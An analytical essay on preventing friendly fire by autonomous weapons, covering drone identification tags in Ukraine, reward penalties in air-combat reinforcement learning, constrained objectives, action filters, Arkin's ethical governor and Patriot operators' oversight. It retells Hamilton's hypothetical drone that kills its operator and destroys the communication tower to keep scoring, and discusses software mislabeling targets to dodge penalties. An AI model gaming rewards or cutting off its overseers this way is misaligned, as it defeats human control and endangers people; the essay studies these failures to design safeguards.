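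In *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Nover interviewed Kateryna Bondar, who used to work at Ukraine's defense ministry and now studies military AI. Bondar described cases in which recognition software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but people she had talked to in every branch of the forces said they did not yet trust the technology because it raised far too many false alarms. They kept a person in charge of the final decision, more for safety than for ethical reasons. Bondar's contacts had good reason to want a working autonomous weapon, so their distrust is fairly strong evidence that the technology was unreliable.

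People make the same mistake with far more information. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. The reports agreed, but movement on a ridge looks much the same whichever side is moving. Software that combined these inputs might have reported higher confidence with no new evidence of whose soldiers they were, though Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped.

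Telling the weapon where its own soldiers are requires prompt, reliable communication. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulties of linking people and robots in battle, including limited bandwidth, delays and intermittent signals, and notes that a team leader may die or a subordinate may become isolated. In one minute, a soldier walking at 1.5 meters per second covers 90 meters, and a vehicle at 36 kilometers per hour covers 600. A weapon that relies on minute-old positions therefore has to keep its fire at least that far from each reported friend, so it cannot attack enemies within that distance.

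Soldiers can also wear infrared markers that friendly night-vision equipment picks up. An enemy with similar equipment can see the markers too, so troops have reason to switch them off, much as pilots over Vietnam did with their transponders.

When a side includes both people and machines, the penalty for hitting a friend could also depend on who or what is hit. A commander might accept some risk to a cheap drone that would be unacceptable for a soldier, so the penalty could be, for example, 9 for hitting a friendly drone and 999 for hitting a friendly soldier. The weapon would then have to tell friendly soldiers from friendly robots, as well as friend from foe.

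### The same vehicles and drones on both sides

Russia and Ukraine both inherited Soviet vehicles and helicopters, and both use Chinese commercial drones, so recognizing a model often gives little information about which side owns it. Suppose a sector holds 30 Russian and 20 Ukrainian tanks of the same model. Even if a Ukrainian weapon identifies the model perfectly, each tank has a 40 percent chance of being Ukrainian. With the dogfight simulator's penalty of 2 and no penalty for missing an enemy, the weapon fires only when that chance is below 33 percent, so it would hold fire. If only 10 of the tanks were Ukrainian and 30 were still Russian, the chance would be 25 percent, and the weapon would fire at all 40, including the 10 Ukrainian ones.

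Progress in target recognition is easy to misinterpret. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, based on interviews with more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts, quotes a company founder whose software identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. The founder demonstrated the software on images of Russian combat vehicles, but that demonstration doesn't show how often it would misidentify a Ukrainian vehicle as Russian. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard said that nobody had cleanly solved the identification problem. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces reported that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot.

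Those who need a solution now have turned to electronic tags. The best-documented system is UA DroneID, which the volunteer organization Aerorozvidka and the security company Cossack Labs developed with the support of two Ukrainian ministries. A Cossack Labs diagram shows an interrogator sending a drone an identification request and a module on the drone returning its tag in a coded reply. The drone's ground station also sends its position to a shared network. Units keep a local copy of this data, which gives them a shared map that can help when a drone does not reply.

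dev.ua's *Aerorazvodka and Cossack Labs presented UA DroneID* reports that before the system existed, units often coordinated flights in chat groups, and up to half of downed Ukrainian drones fell to their own side's jammers, air defenses and interceptors. Aerorozvidka says that such incidents have since fallen by about 90 percent. If 100 drones were going down in some period and 50 of them were friendly fire, that would reduce the total to 55. Few changes in tactics could save as many.

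The figures come from the developers, who have an interest in them, and other things changed in the war over the same period. The figures also include jamming, which disrupts every drone on a frequency rather than a chosen target. A tag can tell operators that a friendly drone is nearby, but that is different from stopping a weapon that has misidentified its target. Even if the true reduction were half as large, it would be much better evidence for identification equipment than any simulation has produced for a friendly-kill penalty.

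UA DroneID also has to work with drones from many manufacturers. More than 15 had joined by the 2025 presentation, and the developers keep the requirements minimal so that others can join quickly. They consider international standards often too general or too heavily regulated for Ukraine's needs. That is understandable in a war, but a Ukrainian tag that NATO interrogators could not read would recreate the coalition problem. The developers also plan to protect the modules physically, since a captured one might otherwise let a Russian drone pass as Ukrainian. The system covers reconnaissance drones, bombers, interceptors, and robots on land and water, but dev.ua mentions no equivalent for soldiers on foot.

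Russia has a similar project. SOFX's *Russia tests new drone IFF system for military and civilian use* reports that the state company Rostec announced a transponder for drones in April 2025, with flight tests planned for that summer and production later in the year. UNITED24 Media's *Russia integrates friend or foe recognition into battlefield drones* reports that officials indicated it might also be fitted to military reconnaissance drones. Even crewed Russian aircraft are still at risk from their own side. Militarnyi's *Russian Mi-8 Lost on October 1 After Being Shot Down* reports that a Russian Su-35 fighter shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter on October 1, 2026. Ukraine also flies the Mi-8, but it is unclear whether that contributed.

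A tag doesn't have to transmit anything. Tel Aviv University's *Next-Level Drone Detection Could Enhance Airspace Protection* describes wing tags that alter a drone's radar echo so a neural network can classify the drone as friendly or hostile in cloud or fog. Such a tag can't run out of power or reveal the drone by answering a query. But it may be harder to change than a code, so an enemy who worked out the pattern might be able to copy it for some time.

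Ukrainian forces also avoid the problem by having a person choose the target. In last-mile targeting, as the Kyiv Independent explains, the pilot selects and locks on to a target before the software takes over, so the software never has to determine whose vehicle it is. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes an interceptor that automates 95 percent of the work of downing a Shahed-type attack drone. The operator still selects the target before the interceptor identifies and attacks it. The Shahed's distinctive shape also helps, as long as only the enemy flies that type over Ukraine.

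Another shortcut is to treat everyone in a given area as an enemy. In 2024 a Ukrainian company sent ten quadcopters toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and they killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes the company's owner as saying that everything found in that area would be dead. The drones had no link to an operator, and the company has not repeated the trial.

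The drones apparently relied on the area, rather than a list of friends, to avoid friendly fire. This can work if no friendly forces are there, and the drones don't need to recognize uniforms or tanks. But nobody could have warned them about a lost Ukrainian patrol, and a friendly-kill penalty in training would not have helped, because the drones had no information about which forces were friendly.

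### Civilians and neutrals

Software that labels everything as either friend or foe has no label for a farmer or a foreign merchant ship. Civilians can't answer a military query, and nobody can list them all. If the software treats everyone who is not a friend as an enemy, the penalty for killing friends doesn't protect civilians, and the software is rewarded for killing them.

The firing rule shows how much this matters. Let *q*e, *q*f and *q*c be the probabilities that a contact is an enemy, a friend or a civilian. With a penalty *L*f for killing a friend and *L*c for killing a civilian, and with *g* and *m* again standing for the reward for a kill and the cost of a missed enemy, firing pays when:

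*q*e(*g* + *m*) > *q*f*L*f + *q*c*L*c

Suppose a contact is 60 percent likely to be an enemy, 39 percent likely to be a civilian and 1 percent likely to be a friend. With *g* = 1, *m* = 0 and a penalty of 20 for friends only, firing scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points on average, so the weapon fires. If the same penalty also applies to civilians, the score is 0.6 − 0.2 − 7.8 = −7.4, so the weapon holds fire. The law protects civilians whatever labels the software uses, so penalizing only friendly kills leaves out a large part of the task.

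Adding the third label is easy in a simulator, where the program already records who is a civilian. On a real street, whether someone counts as a civilian may depend on what they intend to do. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. RFE/RL reports the view that manufacturers often call their drones safe because the software distinguishes friendly troops and civilians, but that anecdotal evidence from the United States and Ukraine indicates it does not always do so. Neither the anecdotes nor the manufacturers' assurances can establish an error rate.

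Telling targets apart in the sky is less straightforward than Ramos suggests when contrasting it with the more cluttered street. The Patriot and Gettysburg accidents both involved aircraft whose crews wanted to be recognized. The sky does have fewer bystanders, and most airliners broadcast who they are.

Recognizing objects instead of people does not avoid the problem. A classifier trained on propane tanks, like the one The Insider described in the Zaporizhzhia drone, is not trained to detect people standing beside a tank. Drones may also fail to recognize surrender. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* opens with a Russian prisoner who saw no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield, only drones, until he surrendered. A drone that identifies enemies by uniform would classify a man in that position as an enemy even if his hands were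 up.

### More teammates than in training

Even if the weapon has a perfect list and every friend is correctly marked, its policy can fail to use this information if training included fewer friends than combat does.

The dogfight software trained in teams of two, so each aircraft needed data only on its nearest teammate. Selmonaj and colleagues then tested the same policies in fights of up to five against five, where each aircraft started with four teammates but still received data on only one. If one teammate is 1 kilometer behind the shooter and another is 3 kilometers ahead, the shooter receives data only on the one behind. The longer-range cannon reaches 4.5 kilometers, so the teammate ahead could be in the line of fire and the policy would have no data on it.

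The researchers found that the proportions of wins, losses and draws stayed about the same as the teams grew, with slightly more wins. They suggested that a larger team copes better with losing one aircraft. But the win rate doesn't count friendly kills, which the researchers reported only for two against two, so the extra danger in larger fights is an inference from the design. The actual number of friendly kills in those fights could be small, because aircraft spread over a wide area may seldom cross in front of each other.

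The mix of aircraft also differed from training, though this may be harmless. In training, an agile aircraft always flew with a long-range one, and no aircraft flew beside its own type. A team of five must include at least two aircraft of the same type.

Some evidence suggests that unfamiliar numbers of aircraft affect behavior. When a team far outnumbered its opponents, the researchers saw some of its aircraft flee under the fighting policy, and they suspected too little training in lopsided fights. With the commander in charge, they tested fights of up to 15 against 15, and most fights at that size ended in draws. The commander takes account of the two nearest teammates, which is better than one but leaves out the other 12.

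The direct fix would be to give each aircraft data on every teammate, but a larger input makes learning harder. A fix that needs less data might be to report the teammate closest to the line of fire instead of the one nearest the aircraft.

### Teammates the software has never met

A policy can also rely on how its training partners behave. In the dogfight simulator, aircraft of the same type share one policy, and the two types trained together. They could develop habits for staying out of each other's way that an ally's aircraft or a human pilot would not share.

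Suppose two aircraft, a shooter and its partner, attack the same enemy. The partner then turns either left, out of the shooter's line of fire, or right, across it. The shooter can fire at once or wait to see which way the partner turns. Waiting scores less than a clean kill because the enemy sometimes gets away.

| | Partner turns left | Partner turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at once | +1.5 | −2 |
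| Wait and look | +1 | +1 |

If the training partner always turns left, the policy will learn to fire at once without looking. The size of the penalty makes no difference, because the partner never crosses, so the penalty never applies. With a new partner that turns right half the time, firing at once averages −0.25 points, and waiting is clearly better. Firing at once is better only if the partner turns left more than about 86 percent of the time.

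Researchers call this problem ad hoc teamwork. The software must cooperate with partners it has never met, without agreeing on anything in advance. One common approach is to give the software several models of how a partner might behave and have it infer which one fits. Suppose one kind of partner turns left 90 percent of the time, another kind does so 10 percent of the time, and both are equally likely at first. After one left turn, the chance of another is 82 percent, so the shooter should still wait. After two left turns, it is 89 percent, and firing at once becomes the better choice. In this example, the shooter loses half a point for each clean shot it delays, but it soon no longer needs to wait if the partner is predictable.

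Experiments with games suggest that the problem is real. In a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that software trained with copies of itself did very well with those copies and much worse with people. Software trained with an imitation of human play did better with people. The game is very different from combat, but a friendly kill in a mixed team would have the same cause, since each partner expects the other to follow a convention that only one of them has learned.

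Developers should train a combat policy with varied teammates, such as separately trained policies, older versions of the policy, simple scripts and imitations of human pilots, and keep some of them back for testing. Selmonaj and colleagues did something similar with opponents, drawing them in the final training stage from policies learned in earlier stages, but the teammates always came from the current run. They cite a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues on cooperating with unforeseen aircraft in large air battles. A useful test would pair a trained policy with unfamiliar teammates and count how many of them it shot down.

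## Can a system get around the penalty, and do hard limits on firing work better?

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI testing, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that found a way around a penalty. The story was a thought experiment, and nobody had run such a test. It spread as news partly because a summary of the conference called it "one simulated test". Willison (2023) quoted that phrase and later corrected it.

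In the story, the drone hunted for surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator approved or refused each attack. Verdict quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone "got its points by killing that threat". The operator's refusals kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator. In Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue*, Hamilton says the drone next destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to call off attacks.

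On June 2 an Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation, according to *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023). Aviacionline reported that Hamilton told the magazine of the Royal Aeronautical Society, the conference's host, that he "misspoke". The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done, but its reasoning about scores is sound and also applies to friendly-kill penalties.

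### Why the tower?

A penalty applies only to the specified event. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 1 point each, the operator refuses to approve attacks on three of them, and killing the operator subtracts 5 points. The last column of the table shows a different scoring that keeps the penalty but gives points only for attacks the operator approved.

| What the drone does | No penalty | Penalty for killing the operator | Penalty, and only approved attacks score |
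|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Kills the operator first | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Destroys the tower first | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The drone can learn to hit the tower without malice or any understanding of what a tower is. If it happens to hit the tower in a few practice rounds and those rounds score 10 instead of 7, training will make that choice more common. This can happen only if the simulator includes a tower that the drone can hit and lets the round continue afterward. The dogfight simulator of Selmonaj and colleagues has no operator and no tower, so this could not happen there.

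A designer could add a penalty for destroying the tower, but then the drone might learn to fly behind a hill where the radio doesn't reach. The designer would have to anticipate every such workaround. Giving points only for approved attacks works better because it removes the reward for unapproved attacks, which all of these workarounds depend on. Hamilton's story only makes sense if the drone may attack without hearing from the operator. A drone that needs approval for each shot gains nothing by cutting off the operator, but it might still gain by making doubtful targets look more certain to the operator than they are.

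For a friendly-kill penalty, the nearest equivalent of the tower is probably the label on the target. Suppose a developer deducts points only when the software destroys something it had itself labeled a friend, and the same training also shapes the labels. If the software labels a doubtful contact a friend and holds fire, it scores nothing. If it labels the contact an enemy and fires, it earns a point and avoids the penalty, even if the contact was a friend. Training would push it toward labeling doubtful contacts as enemies. The simulators described earlier avoid this by applying the penalty using true identities. A developer working with field records would have to find out the true identities some other way, and should train the identification software only on whether its labels are correct.

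A friendly-kill penalty also does not cover harm that a teammate suffers in other ways. In the dogfight scoring, an aircraft loses no points if it leads an enemy to its partner and the enemy shoots the partner down. Nobody has reported that the software learned to do this, but the penalty would not discourage it.

### Small rewards that add up

The air-combat experiments include a real case of a reward weakening a penalty, though a much milder one than Hamilton's. It involves a policy that Selmonaj and colleagues trained to escape from enemies. This policy can normally only lose points, including 2 if the aircraft goes down and 5 if it leaves the map, so a perfect score is zero.

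The researchers tried to improve on this by rewarding the aircraft for keeping its distance. In one version, it gained a tenth of a point for every step it spent more than 13 kilometers from its opponents and lost a tenth for every step within 6 kilometers. In another, it also had to be flying faster than 600 knots to gain the tenth, or slower than 300 to lose it. Twenty steps at a safe distance were enough to cancel the penalty for being shot down, and an episode of the maximum 300 steps could earn 30 points.

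Both versions did worse than penalties alone. The aircraft survived for slightly less time in training and were defeated more often in tests, especially when the reward depended on speed. Replays showed that the faster aircraft left the map more often. The researchers concluded that the penalties had less influence on learning, because an aircraft could be destroyed and still finish with a positive total.

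That explanation seems incomplete. An aircraft that goes down stops collecting points, so a reward for distance should make survival more valuable. The reward may instead drive aircraft off the map, which is only 30 kilometers across, so a place far from the enemy is often close to the edge. Suppose an aircraft flies straight for the edge, earns a tenth of a point per step for 30 steps, and then loses 5 points for leaving the map. Without discounting, the total is 3 − 5 = −2. But training discounts each step of delay by a factor of 0.95, which reduces the 30 small rewards to about 1.6 points and the later penalty to about 1.1. When the aircraft chooses its move, the run for the edge is therefore worth about +0.5, more than an evasive turn that keeps it on the map and earns nothing. Selmonaj and colleagues don't give this calculation, but it fits what they saw in the replays.

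A similar side reward could undermine a friendly-kill penalty. If an aircraft earned a tenth of a point for each step it kept an enemy in its sights, 20 steps would offset the two-point penalty for killing a teammate who got in the way.

Small rewards don't always backfire, though. The same researchers gave the commander a tenth of a point for sensible orders, and its side won 63.7 percent of fights with this reward and 55.9 percent without it. When they replaced the commander's design with a single network that gave orders to all the aircraft at once, the reward made almost no difference (59.1 percent with it, 60.6 without). These results seem hard to predict without running the tests.

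### A limit in place of a price

All these problems come from putting friendly kills on the same scale as everything else, so that enough reward can pay for one. One alternative is to leave friendly kills out of the score and limit them separately. Engineers call this a constrained objective:

maximize the expected reward, provided that expected friendly kills per episode ≤ *d*

The designer chooses *d*, for instance 0.01, or one friendly kill per hundred episodes. The usual way to train toward such a goal is to subtract λ points for each friendly kill, where λ (lambda) is a multiplier that the training program adjusts by itself. After each batch of episodes, the program compares the average number of friendly kills, *k*, with the limit:

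new λ = old λ + η(*k* − *d*), but never below zero

Here η (eta) sets how fast the multiplier changes. With *d* = 0.01, η = 100 and a starting multiplier of 2, three updates might go as follows.

| Batch | λ during the batch | Friendly kills per episode | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 100 × 0.04 = +4 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.03 | 100 × 0.02 = +2 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.008 | 100 × (−0.002) = −0.2 | 7.8 |

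The multiplier is a friendly-kill penalty that adjusts to results. It keeps rising while friendly kills exceed the limit, even if they have become rare, whereas a fixed penalty of 2 points might have little further effect at that stage. It can also rise to offset a reward that someone adds for distance or speed. A limit is also easier for commanders to discuss, since most officers would have an opinion on one friendly kill per hundred fights, but few could say whether a 2-point penalty is enough.

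Selmonaj and colleagues could also have used a constrained objective to compare the scoring designs they tested more fairly. If they had held each design to the same rate of friendly kills, they could have compared only the wins, instead of judging whether fewer friendly kills were worth more draws.

Despite its name, this kind of constraint limits only the average number of friendly kills, so it doesn't block any particular shot and isn't a hard limit. Suppose 5 percent of fights are crowded and all the friendly kills happen in those. A limit of 0.01 friendly kills per episode then allows an average of 0.2 per crowded fight, or one in every five crowded fights. A designer can set a separate limit for crowded fights, but only after noticing that they are riskier.

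Limiting the average can also produce odd behavior when the sensors are poor. In the earlier example of a war with 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile, the sensor wrongly flagged four friends for each enemy. If the limit is 0.4 friendly kills for each enemy that appears, the software can meet it by firing at one flagged contact in ten, chosen at random. It would then stop about a tenth of the enemies and still kill four friends for each one it stopped, so it would meet the limit only by firing less.

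Setting *d* to zero doesn't guarantee that the software will never kill friendly forces. The multiplier would rise after every accident and never come down, so the software would probably learn to stop shooting long before accidents became impossible. The limit also applies only to friendly kills in training, since nothing counts them after training ends.

### Taking the shot off the menu

An action filter is a hard limit. Before the policy chooses an action at each step, a separate program checks the available actions against a rule and removes those that break it. The policy must choose from the rest, however many points a removed action would have earned.

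The dogfight simulator has no such filter, but one would be easy to add. The program would compute each teammate's distance and direction and compare them with the cannon's reach. Suppose a teammate is 3 kilometers ahead and 2 degrees to one side. The long-range aircraft's cannon reaches 4.5 kilometers, so the teammate is in its cone and the filter removes the option to fire, reducing the policy's probability of firing from, say, 80 percent to zero. The agile aircraft's cannon reaches only 2 kilometers, so with a teammate in the same position, the filter would still allow it to fire.

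The filter doesn't learn, so extra inputs don't slow it down. It can check all four teammates in a five-against-five fight, while the policy has data on only the nearest. In Li and Zhao's laser-tag experiment, a fixed rule fires whenever an enemy is centered and close. A filter would only need to add the condition that no white robot is in the line of fire.

A filter can have gaps. The agile aircraft also carries rockets. If the filter covers only the cannon, firing a rocket may become the best remaining way to score when a teammate is in front, and training will favor it. Rockets also take time to arrive, so a filter that checks only current positions would allow a rocket to launch just before a teammate crosses its path. The programmer has to predict where everyone will be when the rocket arrives, and the prediction may be wrong.

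A developer also has to decide whether to use the filter during training. If it is always on, the policy never kills a teammate, so it is never penalized for doing so and never learns to avoid positions where it might. It may rely on the filter completely, which is dangerous if the filter fails. Training with the penalty and adding the filter afterward seems safer. A developer could also keep the filter on during training and deduct points whenever it blocks a shot the policy would have taken.

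The safeguard on Hamilton's imaginary drone depended on a radio link and stopped working when the link did. A filter that depends on teammates' reported positions could have the same weakness when the reports stop. It can instead block every shot until they resume, so that the system gains nothing by losing them. But an enemy could then disarm the weapon by jamming the reports. That may be acceptable for a drone on the attack, but it probably isn't for a ship with missiles coming toward it.

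### Arkin's governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known hard limit on robot weapons, the ethical governor, with US Army funding. It is named after the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them within safe bounds. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls of the weapon. If the attack would break a rule, the governor blocks it and reports which rule it would have broken.

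The governor first checks how certain the identification is. If the certainty is below the level people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it may move to get a better look. The governor then checks the attack against the prohibitions and stops it if it would violate any of them. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in a permanent store that nobody can change without a two-key authorization, while the orders for a particular mission go into a temporary one.

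The governor then checks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If it finds none, the robot holds fire, even though nothing forbids the attack. This is stricter than most filters, which permit anything they don't rule out.

If the attack passes, the governor compares weapons and release points to find the least harmful way to destroy the target. It estimates damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemies and friendly troops. If the harm is too great for a target of that importance, it tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it calls off the attack.

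Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone whose underlying software attacked every enemy it recognized. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral at a cemetery inside the area where the drone could attack. The governor stopped the attack because cemeteries counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was passing between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected bomb releases that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi. Its table of acceptable damage, which used invented values, allowed a few civilian deaths for a target of that importance. The governor therefore protected the hospital with a hard limit but weighed the deaths of the taxi's occupants against the importance of the target, much as a penalty weighs harm to teammates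 against the gain from firing.

In both scenarios the drone had correctly recognized the enemy before the governor did anything. Critics see this reliance on correct recognition as the main weakness. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, has long argued that machines lack the sensing and judgment to distinguish soldiers from civilians. If he is right, the governor will be working from false information, however good its rules are. Others object to the last step because there is no agreed scale for weighing a taxi's occupants against a convoy, and assigning them numbers can make an arbitrary choice look like a measurement.

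Arkin has acknowledged that accurate identification is a major assumption of the design, and expects it to become possible eventually. Until then, the certainty threshold partly addresses the problem by forbidding a robot to shoot when it is unsure. Arkin has also argued that such weapons should be compared with soldiers, who make mistakes too, and has supported a moratorium on the weapons until they can meet that standard.

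The critics seem right about misidentification. A penalty already implies a level of certainty below which the system won't fire. A hard certainty threshold works the same way, except that no reward can override it, and an overconfident classifier will pass either one. But the governor can still help, because many accidents come from poor coordination rather than misidentification. If it has the locations of friendly troops, it can block a bomb drop that would kill them along with a correctly identified enemy.

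### A robot with a guilt value

Arkin also worked on a component that responds to mistakes, called the ethical adaptor, which tracks a number he calls guilt. After each attack, the system compares the actual harm with the harm that the governor had predicted, and raises guilt if the actual harm was greater. It locks out each group of weapons when guilt reaches that group's threshold, starting with the most destructive. When guilt reaches its maximum, the robot may not use any weapon. Guilt doesn't fall during the mission, so later good results don't unlock the weapons.

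Suppose each unexpected death adds 1 to the guilt value, and bombs lock when it reaches 2, missiles at 4 and the gun at 6. The governor predicts no civilian deaths from a bomb, but it kills two people. Guilt rises to 2, so bombs lock and the drone continues with missiles and its gun. If a missile then kills two more people unexpectedly, guilt rises to 4 and only the gun is left.

The mechanism is simpler than its name suggests. It works like a fuse. This is fairly sensible, since several unexpected deaths in a row suggest that something is wrong with the sensors or the predictions, even if nobody knows what. It could limit the damage from the kind of hidden overconfidence that made an Air Force targeting program "confidently wrong". But it acts only after someone has died and the robot has registered the death.

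A lockout also has to act quickly. On the Gettysburg, it would have had only about a minute to prevent the second shot. The call to stop shooting went out by voice, and no software was monitoring for it. Designers could build a weapon that locks whenever it receives such a call on a friendly channel, provided that an enemy could not easily fake the call.

### Limits of area and time

Under the oldest hard limits, a commander allows a weapon to attack only inside a certain area or only until a certain hour. These limits don't depend on recognizing anyone. Arkin's simulated drone, too, could engage only inside designated zones.

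In a Swedish test in January 2026, a drone chose its own target within bounds set by people. *Без втручання людей* (InternetUA, 2026) describes a small BAE Systems drone flying over a test range with software from Scaleout. It detected several objects, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. People had defined the mission and started it, and a pilot with a continuous link stood by but did not intervene. The drone relied on a human-drawn map, according to the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). If the map marked where the drone could attack, the people who drew it had made the most important decision about friendly fire before takeoff.

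Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how the company's targeting software works, using a test near the Swedish town of Karlskoga. It names a different drone and different targets (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle), so it may describe another flight. The software scores each detected object and passes the highest-scoring one to the navigation program. Scaleout mentions no class or check for friendly vehicles. Some object always ranks highest, so if the only vehicle in view is a friendly one that the software has misclassified, that vehicle may become the target. This doesn't matter on a test range, but in a war the area limit would have to prevent it.

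To obey such a limit, the drone has to locate the target. Scaleout reports that a position estimated from a single camera frame was off by 0.5 to 5 percent, presumably of the distance, which at 1 kilometer would be 5 to 50 meters. Averaging many frames reduced the error to 1 or 2 meters. That is accurate enough for most boundaries if the drone has an accurate fix on its own position, but the company lists satellite-navigation drift among the sources of error. Movement is a bigger problem. A truck traveling at 10 meters per second covers 300 meters in half a minute, so a drone that checks the boundary only when it selects the truck may strike well outside the permitted area. It has to keep checking until it strikes, and break off the attack if the truck crosses the boundary.

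A time limit can also apply to a single target. When Scaleout's drone loses sight of a vehicle, it flies to the last known position and resumes the attack if it detects the target again. It might mistake a friendly vehicle that has since arrived there for the target. The software stores the time of the last sighting and uses it to help determine whether to continue the pursuit. Requiring the drone to give up after, say, 20 seconds would reduce the chance of attacking the wrong vehicle.

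Limits on where and when a weapon may fire suit drones sent into enemy territory much better than weapons that defend a place. An attacker chooses where and when to strike, and can keep friendly troops away. A ship has to defend itself whenever a missile arrives, often with its own aircraft nearby. It can still have a protected corridor for returning jets, like the one the Defense Science Board recommended after the Patriot accidents, but if the software never fires into the corridor, an enemy missile flying along it will get through. People can also set the limits wrongly. The Gettysburg's watch believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. If they had programmed a weapon to fire freely from then on, the time limit would not have protected the returning jets.

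### One truck, wrongly labeled

To compare the safeguards, suppose a drone's software mistakes a friendly supply truck for an enemy one. Both armies use the same model of truck, and the software reports a 99.9 percent chance that this one is hostile. A river separates the armies, and the drone may attack only on the enemy's side. The truck is on the friendly side at first, but later the driver gets lost and crosses a bridge.

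| Safeguard | Truck on its own side | Truck across the river |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly-kill penalty below 999 | Not protected | Not protected |
| Constrained objective in training | Not protected | Not protected |
| Filter that uses the software's label | Not protected | Not protected |
| Filter that uses reported positions | Protected if the reports arrive | Protected if the reports arrive |
| Governor's certainty threshold of 99 percent | Not protected | Not protected |
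| Adaptor's guilt value | Protected only if earlier mistakes have locked the weapons | The same |
| Area limit | Protected | Not protected |
| Time limit | Protected outside the permitted hours | Protected outside the permitted hours |

The penalty and the constrained objective could still have helped if training had included friendly trucks that looked hostile, because the policy might then have learned to distrust labels of this kind. But at the moment of the shot, the penalty, the constrained objective, the label filter and the governor's threshold all depend on what the software reports about the truck. Turning a rule into a hard limit doesn't help if the information it uses is wrong. The full governor would do better than its threshold alone, because its mission zones act as an area limit.

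The adaptor might not detect the mistake even after the strike. If the software still labels the wreck as an enemy truck, the result matches the prediction and guilt does not increase. A person who recognized the wreck as friendly would have to correct the record. If the system counts friendly deaths as unexpected harm, that correction might prevent a strike on another friendly truck.

The position filter and the area limit can protect the truck because they use other information. The filter uses reports from the truck's own transmitter and works on both sides of the river. It needs a generous margin because the last report may be a minute old. The area limit needs nothing from the truck, but it can't protect a driver who crosses the bridge.

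Using both protections is better than using either alone. If 1 friendly truck in 100 strays across the river and 1 transmitter in 20 is out of action, only 1 truck in 2,000 would lack both protections, provided the failures are unrelated. But they may be related, because a truck whose electronics have failed can lose its navigation and its transmitter together. Its driver is then the most likely to take the wrong bridge, and nobody receives the truck's position.

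## Does a human check catch a misidentified target?

A person might have caught the mistake with the friendly supply truck by spotting a marking on its roof or remembering that a convoy was overdue. Militaries often rely on a human check as the last safeguard against software errors. It works only if the person can detect the error and can still stop the shot.

### Approving a shot or vetoing it

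Some weapons fire only after a person approves the shot. Others fire by themselves unless a person vetoes the shot in time.

| What the person does | Approval required | Veto only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because of distraction or lack of time | The weapon holds fire | The weapon fires |
| Accepts the software's label without checking it | The weapon fires | The weapon fires |
| Discovers that the target is friendly | The weapon holds fire | The weapon holds fire if the veto comes in time |

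If a system needs approval to fire, it won't shoot down a friendly aircraft because the operator is inattentive, but it will let an enemy missile through if the operator is slow. This is why Patriot crews now engage aircraft manually but usually leave ballistic missiles to the automatic mode. Vetoing an automatic engagement is probably harder than approving a manual one, because the operator has to stay alert through long periods in which the software is right. In a 2017 report quoted by Brookings, Hawley wrote that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring.

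An operator may also give approval without confirming a particular target. CNA (2018), a research organization that works for the US Navy, described how the Patriot operator in the 2003 F/A-18 accident ordered the launchers into "operate" mode, and the system then fired automatically within seconds. By this account, the operator's order only changed the state of the launchers.

To catch an error, a person needs time, information that doesn't come from the suspect software, and some reason to doubt that software. In the F/A-18 case, an American radar plane was tracking the jets and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, as unknowns, but had not matched its tracks to the radar plane's. The operator had not been following the available information. Time was also very short in these engagements, and the crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than 10 seconds to decide.

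Distrusting a weapon system does little good if its crew has no information to tell which recommendations are wrong. If American Patriot crews had refused half of the system's recommendations at random, they would on average have spared one of the two friendly aircraft and let four or five of the nine missiles through.

### Why Patriot crews accepted wrong classifications

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory made the most detailed study of why this check failed. Michael Vane, the general who asked for the study, worried about what he called the operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". In the summer and fall of 2004, the researchers read the accident investigations, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched Patriot crews train.

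Hawley traced the problem to Patriot's design. As its developers automated more functions, they left the operators with whatever the software could not handle. They paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether a person could do them. The operators gradually went from running the weapon to supervising the software that ran it. The people responsible for Patriot assumed that operators would compensate for the misclassifications seen in operational tests, but nobody tested that assumption.

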